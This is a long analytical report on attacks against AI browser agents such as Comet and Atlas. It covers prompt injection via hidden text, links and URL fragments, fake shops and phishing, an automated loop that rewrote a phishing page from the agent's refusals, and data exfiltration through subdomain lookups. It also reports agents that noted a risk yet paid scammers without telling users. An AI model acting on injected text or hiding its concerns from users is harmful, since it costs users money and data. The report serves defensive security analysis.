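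Wu, Hong and colleagues propose checking for contradictions instead. Before the agent acts, their program checks whether the page conflicts with information the agent already has, and whether the action conflicts with the user's goal. A fake Walmart should fail the first check if the agent has Walmart's real address. But a fraudulent shop with an invented name could pass both, because the agent has no information about it and the user does want to buy a watch. The researchers exclude such cases from their definition of an attack, arguing that the risk comes from the task itself, although the customer would lose the same amount of money as at the fake Walmart.

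OpenAI suggests limiting the damage when an agent acts on false information. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who regularly hears false stories and whose employer caps refunds, expecting some of the stories to work. A similar cap on what a shopping agent could spend without asking the user would limit losses at a fake shop even if the agent didn't detect the scam.

### How often Comet failed

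A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so in one run the agent may remark that the address looks odd and stop as a result, while in another it may make no such remark and go on to the checkout.

Guardio says it ran the shop test "multiple times", but doesn't say how many times or how many orders Comet completed. It also doesn't say whether it repeated the other two tests. Its comparison of the agent's decision to a coin toss is a figure of speech, not a measured rate of 50%.

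The lack of a failure rate is a bigger problem in Guardio's tests than in Brave's report. Brave needed only one successful attack to show a vulnerability, because a Reddit comment should never be able to obtain a login code. People also buy things from fake shops, so a single purchase by an agent proves less. Users need to know how often the agent makes this mistake and whether they would make it less often.

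If an agent makes 20 purchases at fake shops and has the same independent chance *p* of being fooled each time, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 64%, and the user loses money once on average. If *p* is 50%, the user has about a one in a million chance of avoiding any loss, and loses money ten times on average.

Most shops are honest, though. If one purchase in 100 were at a fake shop, the chance of at least one loss in 20 purchases would be about 1% at the lower failure rate and 9.5% at the higher one. Some people might accept the first risk for convenience, but few would accept the second, and Guardio's results are compatible with both.

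Even if Guardio had published its counts, a handful of runs would have been too few to estimate Comet's failure rate precisely. For example, three completed orders in ten runs would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 7% to 65%.

### Measured rates from other agents

Fifteen months after Guardio's tests, Wu, Liu and colleagues measured how often agents fall for scams on a much larger scale. Scam sites disappear quickly, so the researchers rebuilt 363 of them from live and archived pages, in 26 languages. They gave ordinary tasks to agents running on six language models. The scams fooled the agent in 11% of attempts with the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in 35% with the worst, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Even at 11%, an agent that visited 20 such sites would have a 90% chance of falling for at least one.

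The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Guardio's fake shop involved both a payment and card details, so the 28% figure doesn't apply to it directly. In several of the published failures, the agent paid from a balance already in the user's account, so it only had to confirm the payment.

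Sites that impersonated a known brand or authority fooled the agents in 10% to 23% of attempts, depending on the model. Shops that took money and delivered nothing fooled them in 16% to 49%. This fits the idea that agents recognise a fake Walmart site more easily than an unfamiliar fraudulent shop.

Most of the failures involved scams that the models could recognise. When Wu, Liu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether the sites were legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the cases that had fooled them. In 45% of the failures, the agent mentioned a specific risk but carried on. One agent questioned a $150 deposit that the site said would not count towards the rent, then paid it to a private landlord. Agents that voiced a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason for going ahead.

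A one-sentence reminder that some websites are scams reduced the failure rate by 24 percentage points in tests on three of the models. It also reduced the share of tasks completed on honest sites, but only by 3 points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. These results are consistent with Guardio's earlier suspicion that Comet disregarded the clues on the fake Walmart site because they were not part of its task.

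These rates may not match those on live scam sites. The researchers made sure every scam site showed a warning sign before the last step, and they had to add one themselves to about half of the sites. A real fraud may show nothing suspicious until after the payment. The researchers also did not test people on the same sites, so the results do not show whether a user would be safer shopping without the agent.

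Wu, Hong and colleagues tested five open-source agent programs with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found a much higher average success rate of 67.5%. Their pages included tricks such as pop-ups demanding identity verification. Their tasks differed too much from those in *ScamWorld* for a comparison to show how much agents had improved, and neither study tested Comet.

### What Perplexity said and changed

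Guardio does not mention notifying Perplexity before publication, and its report, unlike Brave's, has no disclosure timeline. Advance notice would have made little difference for the shop and email tests, since criminals already knew those methods. It would have been more useful for PromptFix, which Guardio presented as a new technique.

Perplexity does not seem to have responded to the report publicly. CyberInsider wrote that the company had not responded, and iTnews asked for a comment but did not print one. In marketing that Windows Central quoted, Perplexity had told business customers that the security they needed was "already built into the core of Comet". When Amazon complained about Comet's shopping agent that October, its lawyers cited press coverage of Guardio's tests as well as CometJacking.

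In November 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced that Comet would ask for permission before making transactions for a user, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update*. The agent would also pause before logging in to accounts, as The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports.

These changes would give a user at a fake shop a chance to check the web address before paying. They would help less with the phishing email, because Comet had already asked the user for the login details. Someone who trusted the assistant enough to provide a password would probably have given it permission as well.

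### A scam page that improved after each refusal

Guardio tested Comet again in March 2026. The first tests used ready-made scams, but this time Chen wanted to find out whether an attacker could use the agent's objections to improve a scam. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* describes how he intercepted the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers, which contained more of the agent's reasoning than the user saw in the chat panel. He also found that anyone with the full link could open the screenshots Comet took, which might show a user's inbox.

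Chen then built a program that read Comet's reasons for refusing a phishing page, rewrote the page to address them, and tried again. The user's request, to log in to a pet shop account and submit a refund form, stayed the same each time.

The first page was deliberately crude, and Comet gave a strong warning. The program improved the design and removed a banner assuring visitors that their information was safe. Comet's second warning was milder and mentioned generic wording, so the program added a personal greeting and more signs of a real business. On the third attempt, Comet inspected the page's structure as well as its appearance and flagged a notice about a login from a new device. The program removed the notice, and on the fourth attempt Comet entered the login details and reported that it had submitted the refund form. The process took less than four minutes.

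Guardio compares this process to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one model produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both learn. In Guardio's test, Comet stayed the same while the attacker's page improved, so the process was closer to guided trial and error.

One successful sequence is also weak evidence that the feedback caused the success. If Comet had a 25% chance of accepting any version of the page, the program would have succeeded within four attempts 68% of the time, even if its changes had no effect. Chen could have checked this by running all four versions many times. The warnings became milder and more specific, which suggests the changes helped, but Guardio doesn't report how often the final page worked.

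Guardio's report therefore goes too far in claiming that a scam page that works once will work on every user of the same agent. The Hacker News (2026), which received the report before publication, did not print a response from Perplexity.

Guardio advises browser companies to make their agents stop without explaining exactly why. This would make it harder for attackers to improve a page, although they would still learn from each refusal that the current version had failed. But users need some explanation, or they may assume that the agent has malfunctioned and enter their details themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues found many cases in which an agent noted a concern in its private reasoning but went ahead without telling the user. A company could keep the detailed reasoning on its own servers and show the user only a short warning about the site.

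## Whether the disclosures share one cause

In their October report, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that Brave's attacks all had the same basic cause: the browsers could take powerful actions but did not keep the user's requests separate from untrusted web content. Three days later, Jordà blamed the same failure for NeuralTrust's attack on Atlas and wrote that the company kept seeing it across many products. If they are right, one good repair might fix most of the problem. Their explanation is the best known, but it does not fit Guardio's fake shop.

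Brave's explanation fits Brave's own attacks well, including the later one on Opera Neon. But the same team designed all of them, and people who have found one weakness tend to look for it again. A fairer test includes attacks by people who were looking for other weaknesses. Eight disclosures from August to October 2025 described ten separate attacks on Comet and Atlas.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | What the user did | Access the attack used | How data or effects got out |
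|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, Comet (Chaikin and Sahib) | Hidden text in a comment | Clicked to summarize the page | Signed-in Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit accounts | Public reply with the email address and login code |
| Fake shop, Comet (Guardio) | Deceptive page with no instructions to an AI | Asked for an Apple Watch | Saved address and card | Order form |
| Phishing email, Comet (Guardio) | Email linking to a fake bank page | Let Comet handle the inbox, then gave login details | Mailbox | Fake login form |
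| PromptFix, Comet (Guardio) | Hidden text beside a CAPTCHA | Asked Comet to deal with a message | Clicking and downloading | File on the user's computer |
| CometJacking, Comet (LayerX) | Request written into a link | Opened the link | Assistant memory, email and calendar connectors | Encoded data sent to LayerX's server |
| Screenshot, Comet (Chaikin and Sahib) | Faint text in an image | Took a screenshot and asked about it | Signed-in Perplexity account | Web address containing the email address |
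| Google Doc, Atlas (P1njc70r) | Faint text in a document | Asked for an analysis | The open document | Altered answer in the chat panel |
| Clipboard, Atlas (Pliny) | Code behind a page's buttons | Gave the agent a task on the site | Clicking, and the user's clipboard | Phishing link ready to paste |
| Omnibox, Atlas (Jordà) | Request inside a broken web address | Pasted it into the omnibox | Opening a tab | Page of the attacker's choice |
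| Tainted Memories, Atlas (LayerX) | Forged request from a malicious page | Followed a link, later asked for code | ChatGPT's memory | Program that fetched the attacker's code |

### Testing the claim

If a language model always took instructions only from text the browser had labelled as the user's, any attack that still worked against it must have a cause other than the model confusing that text with other content.

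The hypothetical model would have stopped the attacks that used the Reddit comment, the screenshot and the Google Doc, because all three relied on instructions placed in a page, image or document. But the Google Doc attack fits only half of Brave's explanation, because the assistant gave a silly answer and took no powerful action.

CometJacking and the omnibox attack could have worked just as well on this model, because both browsers had already labelled the attacker's words as the user's. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher, makes this point about the CometJacking link.

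Jordà's wording is broad enough to cover these two attacks, since both browsers failed to separate trusted from untrusted input. But the failure was in ordinary code that ran before the model received any input, where a programmer can fix it. That fix would not stop an attack that hides instructions in a Reddit comment.

The fake shop contained no instructions that the model should have ignored. The phishing email is harder to classify because it contained a request, which Comet treated as a task. But people who give an assistant access to their inbox want it to act on some of the requests there, such as meeting invitations. Comet's error was treating the message as if it came from the bank.

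PromptFix could have either cause, because its hidden text contained both an instruction to click and a false reason for clicking. A model that ignored the instruction might still have believed the reason, and Guardio's test does not show which of the two made Comet click.

Tainted Memories combined an ordinary web flaw with a later prompt injection. A model could have resisted the injection only if it had a record of where each memory came from.

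Pliny's clipboard attack doesn't fit the claim, because the model never read the attacker's link. Atlas's agent did something normal on a website that an attacker had rigged. In August 2026, Willison discussed a similar attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which the agent ran a harmful file without following any instruction from the attacker. He agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack".

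Three of the ten attacks clearly have the cause that Brave describes, and PromptFix may have it too. CometJacking, the omnibox attack and the later half of Tainted Memories fit Brave's explanation only if it also covers ordinary software errors about who wrote a piece of text. The fake shop, the phishing email and the clipboard attack do not fit even that broader explanation. Brave was right about the attacks it had found, but its explanation does not cover all ten.

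### Isolation and the confused deputy

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a different single root cause, inadequate isolation. The firm reached this conclusion after attacking several AI browsers, which it does not name. It divides the agent's surroundings into four zones: the chat, the servers that run the model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. Harm comes from data moving between zones without enough control.

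The severity of an attack depends on how it can move data. Getting text into the chat was enough to make one assistant claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. An attacker who can also send data out can steal the conversation. If the agent can also bring in data from signed-in websites, the attacker can steal that too. The Google Doc attack only put text into the chat, while the Reddit and screenshot attacks did all three.

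Data can also move from the chat into a website. In one test, a malicious page made the assistant open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then have typed private information into it, believing the account was their own.

Wang and colleagues found that agents moved data between sites even when nobody attacked them, which further supports this explanation. In one of their examples, a web page displays a page from another site inside a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarize what it sees and write the summary in a text box. The agent includes the framed page in its summary and so gives one site's data to the other. Distinguishing the user's words from the text on the page would not prevent this, because nobody has injected an instruction.

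Poor isolation better explains why the attacks did harm than how they began. An agent without the user's logins could still have given the wrong answer about the Google Doc. Isolating the agent would not have stopped the forged request to ChatGPT either, because that came from an ordinary web page. Trail of Bits takes a position close to Brave's, blaming both the model's inability to separate data from instructions and the powerful tools that cross boundaries without adequate controls.

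David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". This description fits almost every disclosure in the table. For example, Comet spent the user's money on a fraudster's behalf, and a browser attached the user's ChatGPT login to a request someone else had written.

Even Pliny's clipboard attack fits this explanation. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that browsers allow some sensitive operations, such as opening pop-ups, only after a click, on the assumption that a person is clicking. In Pliny's attack, the agent made the click that put the link on the clipboard. The Google Doc is the only doubtful case, because changing an answer didn't use the user's authority.

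The Reddit comment, the fake shop and the forged request all used the user's authority against the user. This general explanation is less helpful for choosing repairs, because a developer would have to fix each attack in a different part of the product.

### Access, confirmation and a way out

David C suggests judging how much damage an agent could do by asking what would happen if the attacker could use its tools directly. By this test, the damage Comet could do was alarming.

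The agent could use every account where the user was signed in, even for a task that needed none of them. It often took sensitive actions without asking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* placed Comet at the highest level of autonomy among the agents it surveyed. The agent also had several ways to send data out, including posting comments, opening web addresses and running programs.

The Reddit attack depended on all three conditions. The first-week demonstrations on Atlas did less harm because each lacked at least one. For example, the omnibox attack opened a page but took nothing from the user's accounts. OpenAI's restrictions may have contributed, but researchers had also spent only a few days on Atlas.

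*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described a similar combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication in June 2025, before either browser came out. A single tool can provide more than one of these. For instance, a mailbox contains private messages, and a stranger can add instructions to it by sending an email.

Four of the ten attacks used all three parts. In the Reddit and screenshot attacks, a stranger's comment or image led the assistant to read private account pages and send the data out in a reply or a web address. In CometJacking, instructions in a link made the assistant take email and calendar data and send it to LayerX's server. The fake shop attack also used all three, although nobody injected an instruction. Comet had the user's card details, trusted a fraudster's page, and submitted them through the page's order form.

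The other six each lacked a part:

- The phishing email led to a form that sent data out, but the password came from the user, not from the agent's own access.
- The omnibox attack brought in the attacker's text and contacted an outside site, but took no private data.
- PromptFix, the Google Doc and Tainted Memories exposed the model to the attacker's text. The results were a download, a wrong answer and unsafe code, and none of the demonstrations sent private data to an attacker.
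- The clipboard attack put the agent on an attacker's page, but any theft would have happened later, when the user pasted the link and typed a password.

The trifecta predictably identifies the cases of data theft, since it is close to a definition of how an agent can be used for theft. It is useful in practice because it shows a developer what to remove. It helps less with other harms. An agent that deleted someone's files, as in Jordà's hypothetical attack, would not need to send anything out.

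OpenAI uses a broader test, in which an attacker needs both a "source" (a way to influence the agent) and a "sink" (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Using a tool can be a sink, so the test covers deleted files as well as stolen ones.

Outside communication, the part Willison would usually remove, is harder to remove from a browser than from a chatbot, because a browser agent that can't open pages or submit forms is not much use. Data can also leak when the agent is limited to a list of approved sites. Trail of Bits got data out by making an agent visit Wikipedia subdomains whose names contained the stolen information. The subdomains did not exist, but the browser still had to look up their addresses, and someone watching unencrypted lookups could read the names. Blocking unfamiliar servers would have stopped LayerX's demonstration, but not the Reddit attack, which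 used a site the user was already visiting.

### Brave's four safeguards

In their first report, Chaikin and Sahib proposed that the browser separate the user's instructions from web content, check the agent's actions against the user's request, require the user's approval for sensitive actions, and isolate agentic browsing from regular browsing.

Separating the inputs would have helped most against the Reddit comment, the screenshot and the Google Doc, and perhaps against PromptFix. It would not have helped against the other six attacks in the form in which they reached the agent. It might not have been enough even for the first three. In response to Chaikin and Sahib, Willison wrote that nobody had demonstrated a convincing way to make a model distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. Chaikin and Sahib partly allowed for this by advising that everything the model produces after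 reading a page be treated as potentially unsafe.

This safeguard interferes little with summarizing a page, but it interferes more when the user wants the agent to follow instructions on the page, such as the steps for returning a parcel.

Iqbal tested a stricter form of separation that does not rely on the model's judgement. A program shows the model one part of a page at a time, such as a paragraph or a button, so the text of one part cannot influence a decision about another. The program also blocks actions that the part does not support, so a paragraph, for example, cannot open a website, whatever its text says.

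On 1,091 real web pages with attacks added, 12.8% of the attacks got past this planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. Those that got through could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The method disrupted 3.7% of tasks and took longer. It also assumes the site itself is honest, so it would not protect someone shopping on the fake Walmart site.

Checking actions against the request would have worked best on the Reddit and screenshot attacks, because summarizing a Reddit thread doesn't require opening Gmail, and finding out who wrote something doesn't require opening an account page. But in CometJacking and the omnibox attack, the attacker also wrote the request, so the actions would have matched it. Buying the watch, opening the bank's supposed link, clicking through the CAPTCHA and pressing a button on Pliny's site could all have looked like reasonable steps towards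 the user's goal.

A checker that reviewed only actions would also have missed the altered answer in the Google Doc attack. The forged request in Tainted Memories never passed through the agent, though a checker might have flagged the strange code that ChatGPT wrote later.

Brave and Google have since built such checkers. In Brave's browser, a second model sees the user's request and the agent's response, but not the web page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google version that sees only information about the proposed action. Keeping the checker away from the page makes it harder to trick but gives it less context for its decision. Brave acknowledges that a malicious page could still make the agent write something designed to fool the checker. The extra model also takes time and can reject legitimate actions. Chrome may hand the task back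 to the user after repeated rejections.

Asking the user for approval could have stopped the Reddit attack before the assistant posted its reply. It could also have stopped CometJacking, since someone who had only opened a link would probably be surprised by a request to send their email to an unknown server. It might not have stopped the screenshot attack, which sent data out by opening a web address, which is a routine action.

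Asking the user for approval gives less protection when the user wants the action. The shopper wanted to buy a watch, and the patient expecting test results might have agreed to a download. The victim of the phishing email had already typed a password. Neither the Google Doc answer nor the click on Pliny's button would normally require approval. The action in the omnibox demonstration was also too routine to require it, but deleting files should have triggered a request for approval.

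In LayerX's Tainted Memories attack, the time to ask the user would have been before ChatGPT saved the instruction. Brave's browser shows users any memory the assistant proposes to save and lets them undo it. A similar notice in ChatGPT could have exposed the attack, if it also appeared for memories added through a forged request.

People stop reading approval questions that they see too often. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published this result while promoting an automatic alternative to such prompts. Users would probably notice an unexpected question after clicking a summary button more than one of many in a coding session, but the result is still evidence against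 relying on user approval.

For this reason, Brave decided not to ask permission for every site, and instead asks about actions that its checker flags. According to Parker, Chrome asks before the agent visits certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and tries to ask before the agent makes purchases or sends messages.

Isolating agent browsing would have stopped the Reddit and screenshot attacks, because an assistant asked to read a page or an image could not have opened the user's accounts. At the fake shop, an agent without the saved card would have had to ask the user for one. OpenAI added a small amount of isolation by giving agent tasks a separate clipboard, which removed the route Pliny had used.

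Giving the agent a separate set of browser cookies might not have stopped CometJacking, because the connectors belonged to the user's Perplexity account and might have stayed connected. Isolation would have worked if Comet had also refused to start the agent just because a user opened a link, as Brave's proposal implies. In the omnibox attack, a logged-out agent could still have opened a phishing page, but could not have deleted files from the user's Google Drive.

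A separate browser profile would not have kept the PromptFix download off the user's computer. It would not have helped with the Google Doc answer, with the phishing email once the user had signed in to the mailbox for the agent, or with the forged request to ChatGPT. Websites have conventional defences against forged requests, and none of Brave's four safeguards replaces them.

Isolation would have stopped or limited more of these attacks than any other safeguard, but it also reduces usefulness the most. Brave's own agent works in a new profile that does not share the user's logins, so it can't check an order or a bank balance unless the user signs in again. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advised Atlas users to choose logged-out mode when possible. Trail of Bits admits that this kind of isolation removes much of the convenience that attracts people to AI browsers.

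Trail of Bits therefore proposes a rule that would let the agent keep some access. After reading one site, the agent could contact only that site, and after reading material from several, it could contact none. This would have stopped the Reddit attack when the assistant tried to open Perplexity's account page, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops. Chrome's design is more flexible. It keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google started with a simpler version that tracks only the second list.

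Wang and colleagues let the agent read freely, but label data with the site it came from. The browser asks the user before the agent enters that data into a different site. In their tests, this eliminated unauthorized transfers and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. Under this design, Comet would have had to ask before posting the user's email address and login code on Reddit. But it would also have to ask before copying a flight time from an email into a calendar on another site, and a user who approves many such transfers may approve a harmful one.

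## What counts as a vulnerability: severity ratings, bug bounties and notice periods

When a company receives a report of a security flaw, it first decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. If it does, the company rates its severity, which affects how soon engineers fix it and how much the finder earns. Software companies have long-established methods for this, which worked quickly for two conventional flaws that the security company Hacktron found in Atlas and Comet. These methods suit prompt injection badly, and companies that received the same report in 2025 disagreed about whether it described a vulnerability.

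### How companies rate an ordinary flaw

Atlas gave pages on OpenAI's websites unusual powers, such as opening tabs and listing the addresses of every open tab. Hacktron found a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in OpenAI's forum, which let an attacker run code there as if OpenAI had written it. If a victim visited a malicious page, the attacker could use the forum to watch which addresses the victim opened. Some of these addresses contained temporary sign-in codes, and Hacktron showed that an attacker could use one to get into the victim's files on GitHub.

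A reviewer assesses a report like this by repeating the attack, noting what the victim has to do, and estimating the damage. Hacktron reported this flaw on 23 October 2025. OpenAI acknowledged and fixed it the same day, and paid $5,000 five days later.

OpenAI also listed the flaw in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability its own number so that people can check whether their version of a program has it. The entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), dates from 4 June 2026, more than seven months after the fix. It includes OpenAI's rating of 6.0 out of 10, or "medium", under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor calculates this score by choosing a value for each of several properties of the flaw. OpenAI made these main choices:

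- The attacker can work over the internet and needs no special access.
- The attack is complex, which lowers the score.
- The victim takes part only passively, for example by opening a page.
- The attacker can learn a lot of private information but cannot change data or stop the browser from working.
- The attack does not harm any other system.

The last choice is debatable, because Hacktron's attack reached GitHub, a separate system. Counting that harm would probably have raised the score. The score therefore depends on judgement even for a conventional flaw, and in this case the company that made the product set it.

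### An attack that works only some of the time

Nobody seems to have published a CVSS score for Brave's Reddit attack on Comet, but version 3 of the system has a simple enough formula to try. Suppose an assessor decides that the attack works over the internet, requires no special access, requires a click from the user, reveals a lot of private data, and makes one small change, the posted reply. The assessor also has to rate the attack's complexity as low or high, which the formula represents as 0.77 or 0.44. With low complexity, the attack's "exploitability" is

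8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84.

Under these assumptions, the impact score is 4.72. The formula adds the impact and exploitability scores, then multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the attack spreads from the browser to other systems. The result rounds up to 8.2, or "high". If the assessor chooses high complexity instead, exploitability falls to 1.62 and the overall score to 6.9, or "medium".

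None of these inputs measures the chance that the attack works. An assessor could use the complexity rating to allow for it, but assessors disagree about that rating even for ordinary flaws. In one case from a NIST comparison, one assessor rated the complexity high and NIST's analyst rated it low. The analyst found that the attack didn't require precise timing, secret information about the target, or a position between the victim and the website. By the same test, the Reddit attack would have low complexity and a score of 8.2 whether it worked every time or once in ten attempts.

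Reviewers also have trouble repeating an attack when the company can change the model without notice. ActiveFence used hidden text to make Comet display a false upgrade message, but Comet blocked its first attempts. The attempts began to work after the testers reached the limit on free requests, and kept working after the limit warnings stopped. ActiveFence suspected that Perplexity had switched to a smaller model but could not see what had changed. In another test, Comet refused to summarize a Google document with hidden instructions until the tester added "please" to the request. The testers eventually wrote a version that worked consistently, but a reviewer who tried an earlier one might reasonably have concluded that there was no flaw.

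A CVE entry also usually names the software version that contains the fix. That is easy for the flaw Hacktron found, because Atlas version 1.2025.288.15 stopped giving the forum access to the powerful functions. A company that trains its model to refuse one hidden message can't honestly name a version that fixes prompt injection, because another wording may still work.

None of the ten attacks on Comet and Atlas compared earlier appears to have a CVE number, though they weren't necessarily less serious than the flaw that has one. Without CVE entries, users had no standard place to check what a company had fixed, and PPC Land notes that Perplexity did not publish its own list of the vulnerabilities it had addressed.

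### HashJack and three companies' answers

On 25 November 2025, the network-security company Cato Networks published an attack called HashJack, which worked on assistants from Perplexity, Microsoft and Google. A web address can end with a # sign followed by text called a fragment, which browsers often use to jump to a particular part of a page. The browser does not send the fragment to the website, but all three assistants received the full address (Simonovich, 2025, *Cato CTRL Threat Research*). An attacker could therefore write instructions in the fragment of a link to a real, unaltered website. The instructions took effect when the user opened the link and asked the assistant a question.

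Unlike the request in a CometJacking link, these instructions arrived as background information about the page, so the attack is closer to Brave's.

Simonovich tested HashJack against Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome, using demonstration websites. All three assistants could display an attacker's text beside a trusted page, such as a false support number on a bank's site or a wrong dose on a drug company's. Comet could also send the user's account details to the attacker's server. Copilot asked for confirmation before it opened a link, and Gemini often turned links into Google searches. The same instructions did not work on Atlas.

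Microsoft confirmed the problem on 12 September and reported a fix on 27 October. It said that it had also dealt with similar variants.

A Chrome engineer reproduced the behaviour within two days of the report, but Google rated it low severity and did not treat it as a vulnerability. Google directed Simonovich to a separate programme for product abuse, which marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" on 3 October. The attack still worked on Gemini when Cato published it.

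Perplexity received the first report on 30 July. After Simonovich failed to reach the company, he opened a case on 14 August through Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes and reviews reports for clients. Bugcrowd closed the case as "Not Applicable" five days later, saying it could not identify any security impact. Simonovich sent more examples, and Bugcrowd reopened the case and marked the attack as reproducible. Nothing more happened until 10 October, when Perplexity admitted mishandling the report and gave it the highest severity rating. The final fix came on 18 November, 111 days after the first report.

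Differences in harm explain some of these answers. Comet could send out private data, so Perplexity had good reason to rate the flaw higher than Google did. But Copilot and Gemini had similar problems, and Microsoft fixed Copilot while Google called Gemini's behaviour intended. The two companies seem to have disagreed about whether false text in an assistant's answer is a security flaw. Google presumably intended Gemini to have access to the page's address, but it is hard to believe it intended a stranger's link to change Gemini's medical advice.

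Perplexity responded much faster to a conventional flaw. On 19 August, the day Bugcrowd closed the HashJack case, Hacktron reported an XSS flaw on one of Perplexity's websites. Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity's AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) describes how an attacker could use it to control Comet's agent and read the victim's Gmail. Perplexity released a patch within a day and paid $6,000. The harm was similar to what Brave had shown with a Reddit comment, but XSS is a type of flaw that security reviewers know well.

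The reporting channel may also have made a difference. Hacktron wrote to Perplexity's security address and contacted its security lead directly, while Simonovich's report went through an outside reviewer, Bugcrowd. This suggests that the early "Not Applicable" answers did not always come from people who knew Comet well.

HashJack was the third Comet report, after those from LayerX and ActiveFence, that Perplexity rejected and later reconsidered. Perplexity changed its answer on HashJack one day after raising the severity of ActiveFence's report and within about a week of LayerX's publication, before Cato had published anything. Perplexity may therefore have reviewed its rejected reports after two of them became public. It filed ActiveFence's attack under "Markdown/HTML Injection", a conventional category for content that makes a program display unwanted formatting or links. That category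 describes the false upgrade link well enough, but doesn't explain why the assistant displayed it.

### The quarrel with SquareX

SquareX and Perplexity agreed on most of the technical facts about SquareX's November 2025 ransomware demonstration but disagreed about whether it showed a vulnerability. SquareX had run the ransomware through Comet's interface for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Conventional browsers prevent extensions from starting programs on the user's computer.

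SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes two extensions that came with Comet, called Analytics and Agentic. Users could neither see them in the list of extensions nor turn them off. SquareX attacked the interface in four steps:

1. The researchers made an extension with the same identity as Analytics and loaded it into Comet by hand.
2. The false extension inserted code into a page on Perplexity's website.
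3. The code passed a command to the Agentic extension, which accepted messages from Perplexity's pages.
4. The Agentic extension used the MCP interface to run WannaCry, a well-known ransomware program.

According to TechRadar, Perplexity's Jesse Dwyer called the report "entirely false" and said SquareX had presented false research for the second time. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another browser-security company, partly agreed with Perplexity's objection about developer mode. He said in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that an attacker had to clear "a significant bar" and that there was no cause for panic.

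The best evidence for SquareX's reply, that an attacker could reach the interface in other ways, was Hacktron's account of the XSS flaw from August, published five days after SquareX's report. An attacker with such a flaw might not need the victim to install anything. Perplexity had already patched the flaw, but its existence showed that SquareX's scenario was realistic. Hacktron had also tried and failed to run programs on the victim's computer, though it does not describe trying the MCP interface. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole attack, from a web page to a program on the computer.

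Perplexity and SquareX also contradicted each other about whether the attack required the user's consent. Perplexity told Help Net Security that users had to set up a local MCP connection themselves, specify the command to run, and confirm any further commands. SquareX said it had not set up a connection and that the attack had worked on every copy of Comet for macOS and Windows. It told SecurityWeek that the ransomware ran as soon as Comet reopened, without a request for permission.

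Both accounts could be true if Perplexity asked for consent during the normal setup process and SquareX's code bypassed that process when it called the interface. This would explain why outside researchers could repeat the attack, but it would also mean that the consent questions did not protect users from it. Most people may not have had access to the normal setup process. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity tests Messages integration and usage credits* (2026) reported in February that Comet's options for local and remote MCP connections were still unreleased.

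SquareX and Perplexity disagree even about whether the report reached Perplexity. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing before publishing on 19 November. Perplexity says it received only a link to a Google document that it couldn't open, asked for access, and got no reply. If Perplexity is right, SquareX should have checked that the company could read the report before publishing it.

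Soon after publication, Perplexity changed Comet without announcing it. Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control* reports that SquareX's attack had worked the previous day but now produced the message "Local MCP is not enabled". The change seems to have lasted, since Comet still supported only the connectors in Perplexity's own catalogue in June 2026, according to SegmentStream's *Best MCP Servers for Marketing Analytics in Perplexity in 2026* (2026).

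Perplexity's complaint about how alarming the ransomware video looked was fair, but its "entirely false" response was wrong. Comet had an interface that could run programs, SquareX used it to run one, and Perplexity turned the interface off. A severity rating would depend heavily on the attack route the assessor assumed. An attack that requires the victim to install malware by hand would score much lower than one that only requires the victim to open a page.

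### What the bounty programmes pay for

OpenAI started its bug bounty in April 2023 with payments from $200 to $20,000. The Verge quoted its rule that the content of the model's prompts and responses was "strictly out of scope". BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, a summary of the early rules, says OpenAI excluded problems with a model's behaviour because they are not separate bugs that a programmer can fix and often require extensive research. It also mentions an exception for prompt problems with a direct and verifiable effect on security.

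In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings (*Security on the path to AGI*). That year, it still paid for prompt injection reports only if the finder could show a realistic route to users' data.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate "safety" bounty that explicitly covers prompt injection, for risks that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It accepts attacks in which an outsider's text takes over a user's agent at least 50% of the time and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, remain out of scope. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme covered Atlas and paid up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems if the finder also recommended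 ways to reduce the risk.

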